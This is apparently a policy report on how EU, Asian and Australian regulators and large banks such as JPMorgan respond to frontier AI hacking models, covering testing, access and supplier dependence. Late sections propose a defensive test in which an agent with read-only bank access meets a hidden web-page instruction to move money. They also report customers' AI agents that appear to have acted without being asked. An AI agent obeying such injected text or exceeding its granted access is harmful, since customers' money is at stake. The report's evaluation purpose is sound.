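| Documents, including the developer's own test results | On request |
| Access to the model, and even its source code, for the Office or independent experts | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk in the EU |
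| New safeguards | If the Office's own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Where necessary and appropriate |

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, less than a month after the ESRB published its warning. Unlike AISI, it can fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay up to €1.2 billion.

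CADE's *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI* reports that developers must assess advanced models and mitigate their risks before putting them on the EU market. However, the AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to test each model before its release, and developers don't have to wait for permission.

The power to withdraw a model is also of limited use to banks. If a developer takes a dangerous model off the European market, European banks can no longer use it to look for flaws in their own systems, while criminals outside Europe may still be able to use it against them. A developer could also avoid a dispute by delaying its model's release in Europe, which would worsen the dependence that worries the ESRB. If the US government again asks American companies to withhold new models from foreign testers, as it did with AISI in September, the companies would have to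 choose between refusing that request and risking a European fine.

### Would financial supervisors see the results?

The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to send its evaluations of frontier models to the ECB or national bank supervisors. Confidentiality rules protect much of the information the Office collects, especially trade secrets.

The Act does provide for reports to the ECB about banks' own "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Financial supervisors generally oversee these systems, and national authorities that supervise banks must tell the ECB if their checks uncover anything relevant to its work. They can also ask the AI Office for information about the underlying general-purpose model if they need it to finish an investigation. But these provisions may not help a supervisor find out how well a new model could attack payment systems, because that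 isn't an investigation of a bank's lending software.

Informal contact may fill some of the gap. The Commission has a seat at the ESRB, whose General Board reassesses the risks from frontier AI every quarter. A short warning about what a model can do, and how long banks have before others match it, would often be enough for supervisors to tell banks to patch faster, without access to the developer's source code.

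### The evaluation capacity and the testing platform

The AI Office has legal powers but needs more people who can use them. It employs over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to deal with all the risks of advanced models, not only hacking.

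In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised to increase the EU's ability to evaluate frontier models before their release, including for cybersecurity, and to support rigorous external evaluation. In its press release, the European Commission (2026) said it would launch a call to establish this capacity, presumably by inviting outside organisations to apply to build it. The capacity would strengthen third-party assessment and support the AI Office's regulatory work. The Commission also intends to develop criteria for independent evaluators by 2027, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The plan creates no new legal obligations, so evaluators who want access to a model before its release will have to rely on the AI Act or on the developer's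 cooperation.

The European Commission's *EU action plan cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* also includes a secure testing platform where organisations can try out AI for cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, will build it. The plan lists finance among the sectors the platform should help. A bank could use such a platform to check whether a model detects intruders reliably before connecting it to real systems. This test would not measure how dangerous the model would be if an attacker used it.

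The newest models can be used on the platform only if someone has access to them, so ENISA and the Commission are preparing a "blueprint" for how European organisations can get access to advanced models for cybersecurity. The blueprint responds to the ESRB's call for access, but it is guidance for organisations, and American developers and the American government do not have to follow it.

### Is 2027 too late?

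The Commission's timetable looks slow compared with the progress of the models. If open-weight models stay as far behind the leading models as they have been recently, then by early April 2027 anyone will be able to download one as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If the EU's testers start work later that year, their first results could come after criminals have such a model. The ECB study by Wendelborn and co-authors suggests that attackers may not need one that capable.

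The Commission describes the plan as an initial response that builds on existing work. The AI Act already requires developers to test their models, and the AI Office can already appoint independent experts to examine one. The ECB demanded action plans before European model tests were available, and banks can patch, isolate and back up their systems without knowing a model's exact score.

This serves the banks' immediate work well, but it doesn't meet supervisors' need to know how much time the banks have. If European testers started building a range in January 2027 and took five months, as the experts who built AISI's hardest range did, they would finish around June. They would then have to test the models and explain the results to supervisors. Until then, the ECB will probably have to rely on AISI's published results, as the ESRB did for its warning.

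## Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan and Australia: testing banks' defences

The financial authorities of Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan and Australia have responded to frontier AI by pressing banks to improve their defences and share information. None of the four has publicly reported testing a frontier model. The Japanese and Australian supervisors, like the ESRB, cited Britain's AISI on what such models can do.

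| Place | Authority | What it did that the other three did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as central bank and supervises banks | Began developing a test of how banks recover from a successful break-in |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), both central bank and supervisor | Planned trials of AI-based defence tools with the banks' association |
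| Japan | Financial Services Agency (FSA), the supervisor, with the Bank of Japan | Gave firms about a month to prepare, and told them to consider suspending services before an attack |
| Australia | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds | Told firms to plan for a foreign government cutting off their AI models |

### Hong Kong: starting from a successful break-in

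HKMA's *Operational Resilience* (2026), a letter sent to banks on 1 June, reported that, according to a survey, all of them had achieved operational resilience by the end of May. HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), a circular sent the next day, warned that successful break-ins would become more likely. The two letters are compatible because a survey can show that a bank has a recovery plan, but only a test can show whether it works.

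The circular tells banks to review their defences on the assumption that frontier AI will make attacks faster and larger. They also have to check that their suppliers can withstand an attack and have enough staff to help with the recovery. The HKMA had already recommended a "secure tertiary data backup", a third copy of important data meant to survive an attack on the other two. Under the circular, banks that decided against one should reconsider.

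The most distinctive measure is the Cyber Resilience Testing Framework, which the HKMA is developing with a working group of the Hong Kong Association of Banks. Hong Kong already has simulated attacks similar to Europe's threat-led penetration tests. The HKMA expects banks with medium or high inherent risk to run them, according to a circular reposted by regalert.today. The new framework will focus on testing how well a bank responds and recovers after attackers have got in.

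Suppose intruders start altering a bank's payment records on Monday morning, and the bank notices on Thursday morning. It has to isolate the affected systems, restore a clean copy from before the attack, and check three days of payments against other banks' records. If it handles 300,000 payments a day and can check 50,000 an hour, the checking alone takes 18 hours. If the bank had noticed on Tuesday morning, the checking would have taken six hours. A test could also show that the clean copy takes two days to restore, or that nobody knows who is allowed to reopen the service.

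The HKMA has not published the scenarios or said what would count as a good result. It aimed to hold a first trial with selected institutions in late 2026, but by early December it had not publicly confirmed that the trial had begun.

The June circular also announced a Task Force on A.I.-Driven Cyber Risks, which brings together financial authorities, banks, government departments and cyber security experts. One of its main aims is to reduce the "information asymmetry" that arises from fast developments in different jurisdictions. A bank in Hong Kong might otherwise learn of a new attack method weeks after an American bank with early access to a model. On 25 September the HKMA's deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, said the task force would publish results in the coming months, according to 观点新媒体's *港人工智能生成网络风险专责小组未来数月将发布成果* (2026).

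Yuen thought frontier AI had not fundamentally changed how banks should manage cyber risk, but that standards had to adapt to faster and larger attacks. He also said that about half of banks had not yet assessed whether their systems were ready for encryption that resists quantum computers, even though the banking sector had just reported itself resilient.

Hong Kong's regulators have also started to map which firms depend on the same technology. HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Cross-Sectoral Cyber Mapping Exercise* (2026) covers banks, securities firms, insurers and pension trustees. The map has three layers: financial services, the operations and applications that support them, and the underlying IT infrastructure. According to the HKMA (2026), the regulators began collecting data from around 50 institutions in late 2025, so the project predates Mythos. If a flaw were found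 in a database program, a supervisor could use the map to see which payment services might stop and which firms to call first.

### Singapore: trying out AI for defence

In late April the Association of Banks in Singapore was already helping its members monitor the threat and share intelligence, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026). In early May MAS met the chief executives of major financial institutions. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also urged the owners of critical systems to commission a board-level review, according to Oh's *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (2026).

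On 28 July, MAS and ABS (2026) made this cooperation more formal by announcing a joint taskforce, whose members had been meeting since May. It includes the three large local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the stock exchange, and two companies that run payment services. The taskforce will share experience of using AI in cyber security, write guidance for the industry, and test advanced AI-enabled tools.

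These trials should show whether a tool works well enough for banks to use. Suppose a bank's computers record two million events a day, 20 of which come from an intruder. A tool that detects 90% of the intruder's events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 18 correct alarms a day and about 2,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, there would be about 200 false alarms, which a security team might be able to check. The tool's maker may have measured this rate at a company with very different systems, so banks have good reason to measure it themselves.

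The taskforce has not announced tests of how well a model could attack a bank, or published results from the trials it planned.

### Japan: a month to prepare

Japan involved the AI developers directly. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the central bank's governor and the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Afterwards she called the danger "already upon us", according to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Okasaka reported for Reuters that a working group of 36 organisations followed in May, chaired by a security executive from Mizuho, one of the three banks.

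The FSA's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, along with associations that represent small regional banks. The developers could tell banks what their next models might be able to do, but they also sell AI tools for defence, so they have an interest in how banks see the threat. The FSA keeps the discussions secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the developers had.

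On 22 May, eight days after the group first met, the FSA and the Bank of Japan sent financial firms a formal request with nine measures. The FSA's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) gives about one month as a general guideline for carrying them out. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 18 days after the request, before that month was up.

Most of the measures prepare firms for a flood of patches. Firms first choose their most important services, especially those that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking. They then close unneeded network connections, remove unnecessary administrator accounts and install overdue patches. Staff from other IT projects may have to help. The FSA also warns firms not to rely too much on the standard severity scores for flaws, because attackers increasingly exploit low-scoring ones.

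Many Japanese firms outsource their maintenance, so the request tells them to check whether their contracts cover urgent patching at night and on holidays, and whether a supplier could serve all its customers at once. Suppose a supplier promises each of 60 banks a patch within two days but can patch only ten banks a day. It can keep this promise in a normal week, when three or four banks need help, but if all 60 need the same patch at once, 40 will get it late. No bank could discover this from its own contract, so the FSA wants firms to decide in advance what they will do if their supplier is overwhelmed.

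The FSA is more open than the ECB about the risks of patching quickly. It suggests that firms consider testing patches less thoroughly, and tells top executives that this may cause more system failures.

The request also asks executives to consider suspending an important service before anyone has attacked it. Suppose a bank learns of a serious flaw in its internet banking and needs *d* days to fix it. If there is a probability *p* that attackers would strike in that time and put the service out of action for *L* days, suspending it loses fewer days of service on average when

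*p* × *L* > *d*.

If a repair takes one day and an attack would cause a 20-day outage, the bank should suspend the service when the chance of an attack is above 5%. This calculation leaves out stolen money, which strengthens the case for suspension, and the alarm that a sudden closure might cause, which weakens it. The alarm could be considerable if dozens of small banks share one system and all have to close it on the same day. The FSA wants firms to set their criteria and procedures beforehand, including for shared systems, which seems wise because a board is unlikely to estimate the chance of an attack calmly during an emergency.

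### Australia: when another government controls access

Before Mythos, APRA was already concerned about how firms used AI. In 2025 it reviewed 11 banks, insurers and pension funds, and found that their risk management was not keeping up with their use of AI. Some relied heavily on one provider for several purposes. In a letter of 30 April, APRA told firms they needed credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026).

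The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June made this advice more urgent. On 24 June, while the controls were still in force, Therese McCarthy Hockey, a senior official at APRA, described frontier AI as a "sovereign access risk". She meant that an Australian bank could lose a model it depends on because of "a regulatory decision made overseas", even if nothing was wrong with the model or its developer.

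A second supplier is the usual protection against losing the first, but it helps much less if the same government controls both. Suppose a bank can use either of two American models, and each has a 2% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 0.04%. If there is also a 3% chance that the US government bars foreigners from both models, the chance of losing both rises to about 3%. A supplier in another country would reduce this risk. So would running an open-weight model on the bank's own machines, because no government could switch it off remotely, though it would probably be several months behind the best closed models.

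How much protection a bank needs depends on what the model does. Losing a model for two weeks is inconvenient if the bank uses it once a month to search old code for flaws, but a bank that uses one to screen payments for fraud needs a replacement within minutes. McCarthy Hockey therefore told boards to ask who controls access to a model, where it is hosted, what data it handles, and what would happen if someone withdrew it.

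The risk goes beyond AI models. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reported in November that 80 of the top 100 service providers were offshore. APRA's 2027 stress test will be the first to include disruption caused by AI.

### Sharing what the first users learn

McCarthy Hockey expected the largest Australian organisations to get early access to frontier models, and asked them to share what they learned with other firms and suppliers, including vulnerabilities, the models' limitations, ways around their safeguards, and good uses in defence. Sharing would spread some of the benefit of early access to small firms that could not get the models or lacked the staff to use them.

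But sharing can also help attackers. If a bank tells 380 firms about an unpatched flaw, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 32%. A bank should therefore normally tell the software's maker first, and give other firms only what they need to protect themselves. It can more freely share its methods, such as which instructions made the model most useful for checking old code.

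APRA made this request in a speech, so it was an expectation rather than a binding rule. To encourage sharing, it held nine roundtables in June and July with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and financial firms' conduct. More than 600 people from over 380 organisations took part, and Australia's cyber intelligence agency supported the meetings. The roundtables' findings appeared on 27 August, according to APRA (2026).

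APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that participants agreed basic security was still essential and AI tools could not replace it. They thought AI was promising for defence, but found few tools that were well controlled, measurable and usable on a large scale. They also wanted boards to settle important questions, such as who may shut down a system, before a crisis. The regulators advise treating any such decision that a board would first debate during an attack as a priority gap.

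Some larger firms had already arranged practical workshops for other firms, and ASIC (2026) found this willingness to help particularly encouraging. Firms that need to exchange commercially sensitive information can apply to the competition regulator for an exemption, but they may not have time for this during an attack.

The findings record what firms said about their preparations, but nobody tested whether those preparations worked. The threat became clear to many boards when Anthropic announced Mythos, so a developer's account of its own product had done more to get their attention than any independent test. By November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had worsened (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

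### Why the four rely on tests by others

Japan, Singapore and Australia have their own AI safety institutes, but the main documents in which their financial authorities respond to frontier AI cite no test results from these institutes. Japan comes closest to using its institute, which sat in the FSA's working group, but whether the institute contributed test results is not public.

The FSA and APRA instead cited AISI's April report on Mythos Preview. The FSA stressed that AISI had not established whether frontier models could attack well-defended systems, and concluded that firms should keep improving their basic security. APRA stressed that Mythos could link several minor flaws into a major breach, and concluded that firms should patch such flaws sooner. The two conclusions are compatible, but APRA's summary left out that AISI's simulated network was weakly defended.

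Of the four, Hong Kong has come closest to testing AI itself. The HKMA is developing a toolkit with the Bank for International Settlements, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. It should help banks and supervisors judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable, and the partners hope to release it in early 2027, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). A bank could use it to check a customer service assistant, for example. This is closer to model validation than to a test of how well a frontier model can hack.

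None of the four authorities has publicly explained why it doesn't test frontier models. Access was probably one obstacle. Anthropic added Australia and Japan, among other countries, to Project Glasswing in June, as Crisanto and colleagues note, but the US government interrupted access to the newest models within days. Access can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Japanese government and major financial institutions obtained access to Mythos, according to Global Finance. If the government measured the model's abilities, it has not published the results.

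Cost and expertise probably matter too, because a supervisor would need a very secure laboratory and specialists who could otherwise be helping banks to patch their systems. Using British test results is also reasonable in principle, because a model that can exploit a flaw in a widely used program in London can also do so in Tokyo or Sydney.

It works less well for software that is common only in one country, such as the systems that Japan's regional banks share. It also depends on AISI getting each new model in time and publishing what it finds, and Asian and Australian supervisors control neither. In September the US government asked developers to delay giving AISI their models, which could also delay the evidence that these supervisors use. APRA's questions about who controls access to a model, and what happens if someone withdraws it, also apply to a supervisor that depends on another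 country's tests.

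## JPMorgan and other large firms: private access and joint demands

Supervisors in Tokyo and Sydney relied on AISI's published tests to learn what Mythos Preview could do. The largest American banks could try the model themselves, and JPMorgan Chase had access from the start. JPMorgan has also helped build two business groups that deal with AI. Large firms have asked for access to models, warnings about incidents and more influence over policy, but neither group is known to have asked for independent tests of frontier models.

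### What JPMorgan did with Mythos Preview

JPMorgan, a Glasswing partner, got access to the model for defensive work, which for a bank mostly means searching its own code and systems for flaws. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials encouraged banks to use the model this way, and that Citigroup was also trying it by mid-April.

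JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model had revealed many vulnerabilities, but the bank does not appear to have published how many it found, how serious they were or how long it took to fix them. It has good reason to keep the details secret, although publishing a total after the repairs would help attackers very little. According to S&P Global, the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, acknowledged that the newest models seemed much more capable, but described the threat as part of a "continuum" that the bank had dealt with for a long time.

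A bank that uses Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own code can't tell from the results whether the model is excellent or mediocre, because it doesn't know how many flaws the code contains. Finding 400 flaws would be 80% of the total if the code contained 500, but only 20% if it contained 2,000. This work is therefore not an independent test of the model, although press reports often call it "testing".

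Comparing two models on the same program is more informative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that its previous model had found about 30 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and Mythos almost 300, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. But Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the second search may have used more computing time or staff. JPMorgan could run both models on the same piece of old code with the same budget, and ask staff to judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. It has the money and specialists to do this but has not publicly reported such a comparison.

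The developers also learn from banks' use of their models. BNY had early access to the hacking models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chief executive, Robin Vince, said the companies wanted feedback and real-world testing (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). As in an ordinary product trial, the developer can use the feedback to improve its model, but supervisors and other banks may never see that feedback.

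### What the joint efforts ask for

Financial firms have taken part in at least four joint efforts on AI risks since the summer.

| Joint effort | Financial firms involved | Main aim | Public position on testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, expanded in September | JPMorgan and 15 others | Protect infrastructure that several industries share | None of its stated aims mentions it |
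| Open letter on AI defence, reported in September | Visa and Mastercard, among others | Get advanced AI to infrastructure operators | Not among the reported recommendations |
| America's AI Deployer Council, launched in November | JPMorgan | Give companies that use AI a bigger say in policy | Not in the published extracts from its letter |
| Banks' effort to "stress-test" frontier models, reported in August | Not public | Look for security vulnerabilities | May involve model tests, but no details are public |

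The fourth effort sounds the most like a model test. Almazora (2026) mentions it in one sentence of *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* and describes it as separate from Dimon's work with the Alliance. The banks may be trying to break the models' safeguards, which would test them, or they may only be using the models to look for flaws in their own software, as JPMorgan did under Glasswing.

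### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

A bank with excellent defences can still be unable to make payments if its power or telephone company is down. Dimon told investors in April that banks were "rather well protected" but that some of what they rely on was not, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*.

Suppose a bank's own systems have a 0.2% chance of causing a severe outage in a given year, and its power, telecoms and cloud suppliers each have a 1% chance of causing one. If these outages are independent, the bank's total risk is about 3.2%. Halving the risk from its own systems would reduce the total only to 3.1%, while halving each supplier's risk would reduce it to 1.7%. JPMorgan therefore has a strong interest in how well other industries protect themselves.

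Nine companies, including JPMorgan, Mastercard and the insurer AIG, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure as a nonprofit in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Utility Dive reports that the alliance's members were alarmed by cuts at the federal agencies that help protect infrastructure. They wanted to prepare for emergencies that happen at the same time, such as a natural disaster and a major cyberattack in the same region.

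In July Dimon began calling the heads of other large companies to invite them to join an expanded group that would also deal with AI. The outreach had drawn more than 40 companies by the time Reuters disclosed it on 5 August, according to Almazora. The members were to develop a common view of how companies use AI, the risks this creates and the safeguards they need. They would then pass their conclusions to the Trump administration to guide policy, according to FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’*. The organisers planned a first meeting with prospective members in August and wanted to complete the group by the end of 2026.

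On 29 September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it had nearly fifty members in six sectors, with Dimon as chair. Its sixteen financial firms include all the largest American banks, but no community bank. The Alliance's seven aims include making open-source code safer, helping organisations adopt AI securely and recovering faster from attacks. Another is to understand "cyber risk created by LLMs" (large language models) on an ongoing basis and fix vulnerabilities. That aim could justify testing models, but the Alliance has not announced any such tests or named anyone to run them.

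Geller (2026) reported in November, in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, that the Alliance had asked chief executives to test their companies' own preparations. This is much like what supervisors have asked of banks, although the Alliance can't order anyone to follow its advice.

### A bigger say for companies that use AI

JPMorgan, General Motors, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November. "Deployers" are companies that use AI in their business instead of building it. In an open letter, the seven argued that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

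John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave Mills two examples of what worries its members. AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the companies that use their models. Companies that have built a model into critical systems may also face new risks if the developer or the government suddenly shuts it down because of a safety problem.

Incident reports can reveal problems that pre-release tests missed. Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes deletes records when it merges two customer accounts. JPMorgan has nearly 1,000 live uses of AI, according to Almazora. If 30 of them use that model to merge accounts, the bank could pause them the day the developer warns it. Without a warning, it may not discover the fault until customers complain.

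The worry about sudden shutdowns partly conflicts with what supervisors want. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants intervention to be possible after a model's release, and American examiners ask banks whether they have kill switches. The two demands are compatible if banks have a backup way to do the work, which they need anyway in case a supplier fails. But a bank that has not paid for a backup has a reason to lobby against fast shutdowns.

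### Requests for access and guidance

The signatories of the open letter on AI defence included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that they also recommended faster repair of serious flaws and more government funding for cyber defence, but made no financial commitments of their own. IANS Research pointed out that the recommendations rest on the assumption that wider access to frontier models will make infrastructure safer. This is often true, but less so for a small company that already finds flaws faster than it can fix them. Wider access also brings the developers more customers.

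Trade bodies have focused on banks' own practices. The Institute of International Finance has called for faster patching and more tolerance of planned downtime. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reports that the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which firms warn one another about attacks, published guidance on the risks of adopting generative AI. Neither measure involves outside testing of a frontier model.

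### Why banks might want a shared test

Banks can lose money because of models they did not choose. Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that customers have given AI agents the passwords to their bank accounts, and that some agents appear to have acted without being asked. The banks said they had seen no rogue agents or hacks affecting customers' money. But a bank can't inspect the model behind a customer's agent, and if money disappears, the customer will probably call the bank first.

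JPMorgan has taken steps to block such agents while it looks for secure ways to let customers use them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that banks should let customers grant agents limited access, starting with read-only access to account information. An outside tester could help with both approaches by giving an agent permission only to read a balance, having it visit a web page that contains a hidden instruction to move money, and recording whether it tries to make a payment. Banks could then decide which agents to admit, instead of blocking them all or trusting their makers.

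Banks also need evidence for their supervisors. When an examiner asks whether a bank can control its AI agents, the bank can show its own tests of how it configured them, but it usually has to rely on the developer for tests of the underlying model. A detailed report from an outside tester would let examiners check whether the tests covered the bank's uses of the model.

Cost is another reason to share. If a thorough test of one model costs $2 million and fifty banks each commission their own, they spend $100 million. If they share one test, each pays $40,000. But all fifty would rely on the same testers and could overlook the same danger. If each team has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, hiring three teams that work independently would reduce the chance that all three miss it to 0.8% and raise each bank's share to $120,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because testers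 tend to use similar methods.

Car insurers in the United States already do something similar by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. Insurers benefit because they pay many of the bills when people are hurt. The comparison fits Amodei's view of regulation. When interviewers asked him and Dimon in May about an approval process like the one for new medicines, Amodei warned that the medicine process slows medical progress and suggested the car industry as a better model, according to Fortune (2026). Car makers are free to innovate but have to meet safety standards.

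Banks and insurers could fund a similar institute for frontier models, but none has publicly announced one. Each bank has an incentive to let others pay, especially if the results are public. The tests would also need updating much more often than crash tests, because new models appear every few months.

### The gap between large and small banks

According to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*, the first banks to get Mythos in Japan were the three "megabanks", and in the United States they were also among the largest. The worry is that early access protects the banks that were already best defended.

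Dimon replied that large banks were working together and trying to inform the others. He thought other banks should get the model too, but carefully, and that the government and Anthropic would have to decide when. "We're doing it for the system," he said, according to Banking Dive. Small banks also get the patches for any flaws that the first users find in shared software.

But a small bank gets these patches with less warning. Suppose a large bank finds a flaw in a widely used program on 1 March, tells the program's maker and isolates its own servers the same day. The maker releases a patch on 20 March, and attackers use it to work out an exploit by the next day. A small bank's IT supplier installs the patch on 27 March. The small bank is exposed to the exploit for six days, while the large bank isn't exposed at all.

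The small bank may still be better off than if nobody had searched, because criminals could have found the flaw first and used it for months. So early access can make small banks safer and still widen the gap. The software maker could narrow the gap by telling IT suppliers a few days ahead that an urgent patch is coming, without describing the flaw, so that they have staff ready. According to Fortune, Dimon said in May that companies used to have a week or two to install a patch but now have something like minutes. Few small banks can install one that quickly without help.

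The Alliance has promised to share its advice with infrastructure operators of all sizes, not only its members, which should help with basic precautions. Sharing advice doesn't give small banks a vote on what the Alliance tells the government, though, and they might, for example, want public money for patching more than early access to models.

### Customers and lenders as judges

Large banks are also customers of the companies whose models they would be judging. In May Anthropic announced tools that would let the largest financial institutions configure and run its AI agents, and Fortune (2026) described the company's ambition as becoming "the operating layer for Wall Street". Bank of America says that more than 200,000 of its employees use AI-enabled tools. Once a bank has reorganised that much work around AI, it is expensive to stop using a model because of a test result.

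Some banks also lend to AI developers. OpenAI announced in October 2024 that nine banks, including JPMorgan, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had given it a $4 billion credit line. A damaging test result could make such a borrower less able to repay. The Alliance's members include AI suppliers. Google builds frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. An Alliance test of those companies' models would therefore not be independent unless those members took no part in it.

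A bank that buys AI models may also want them tested honestly, because it is harmed by a faulty model's mistakes. Dimon has been willing to criticise his suppliers. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026) reports that in November he compared using frontier AI for cyber defence to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists. In July he publicly backed the US government's restrictions on Mythos. That support is weaker evidence of impartiality, because the restrictions had left Glasswing members with the older Mythos Preview, so JPMorgan gave up less than the banks that had no access at all.

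Banks could pay for tests despite a conflict of interest if they put money into a common fund and let people who neither work for them nor sell AI choose the tasks and testers and decide on publication. Each bank would probably still have to decide separately which models to buy, because a joint refusal by many of a developer's largest customers could raise antitrust problems. Companies and the US government used to be able to discuss infrastructure risks privately in a council without worrying about antitrust, but the Trump administration abolished it, according to Utility Dive.
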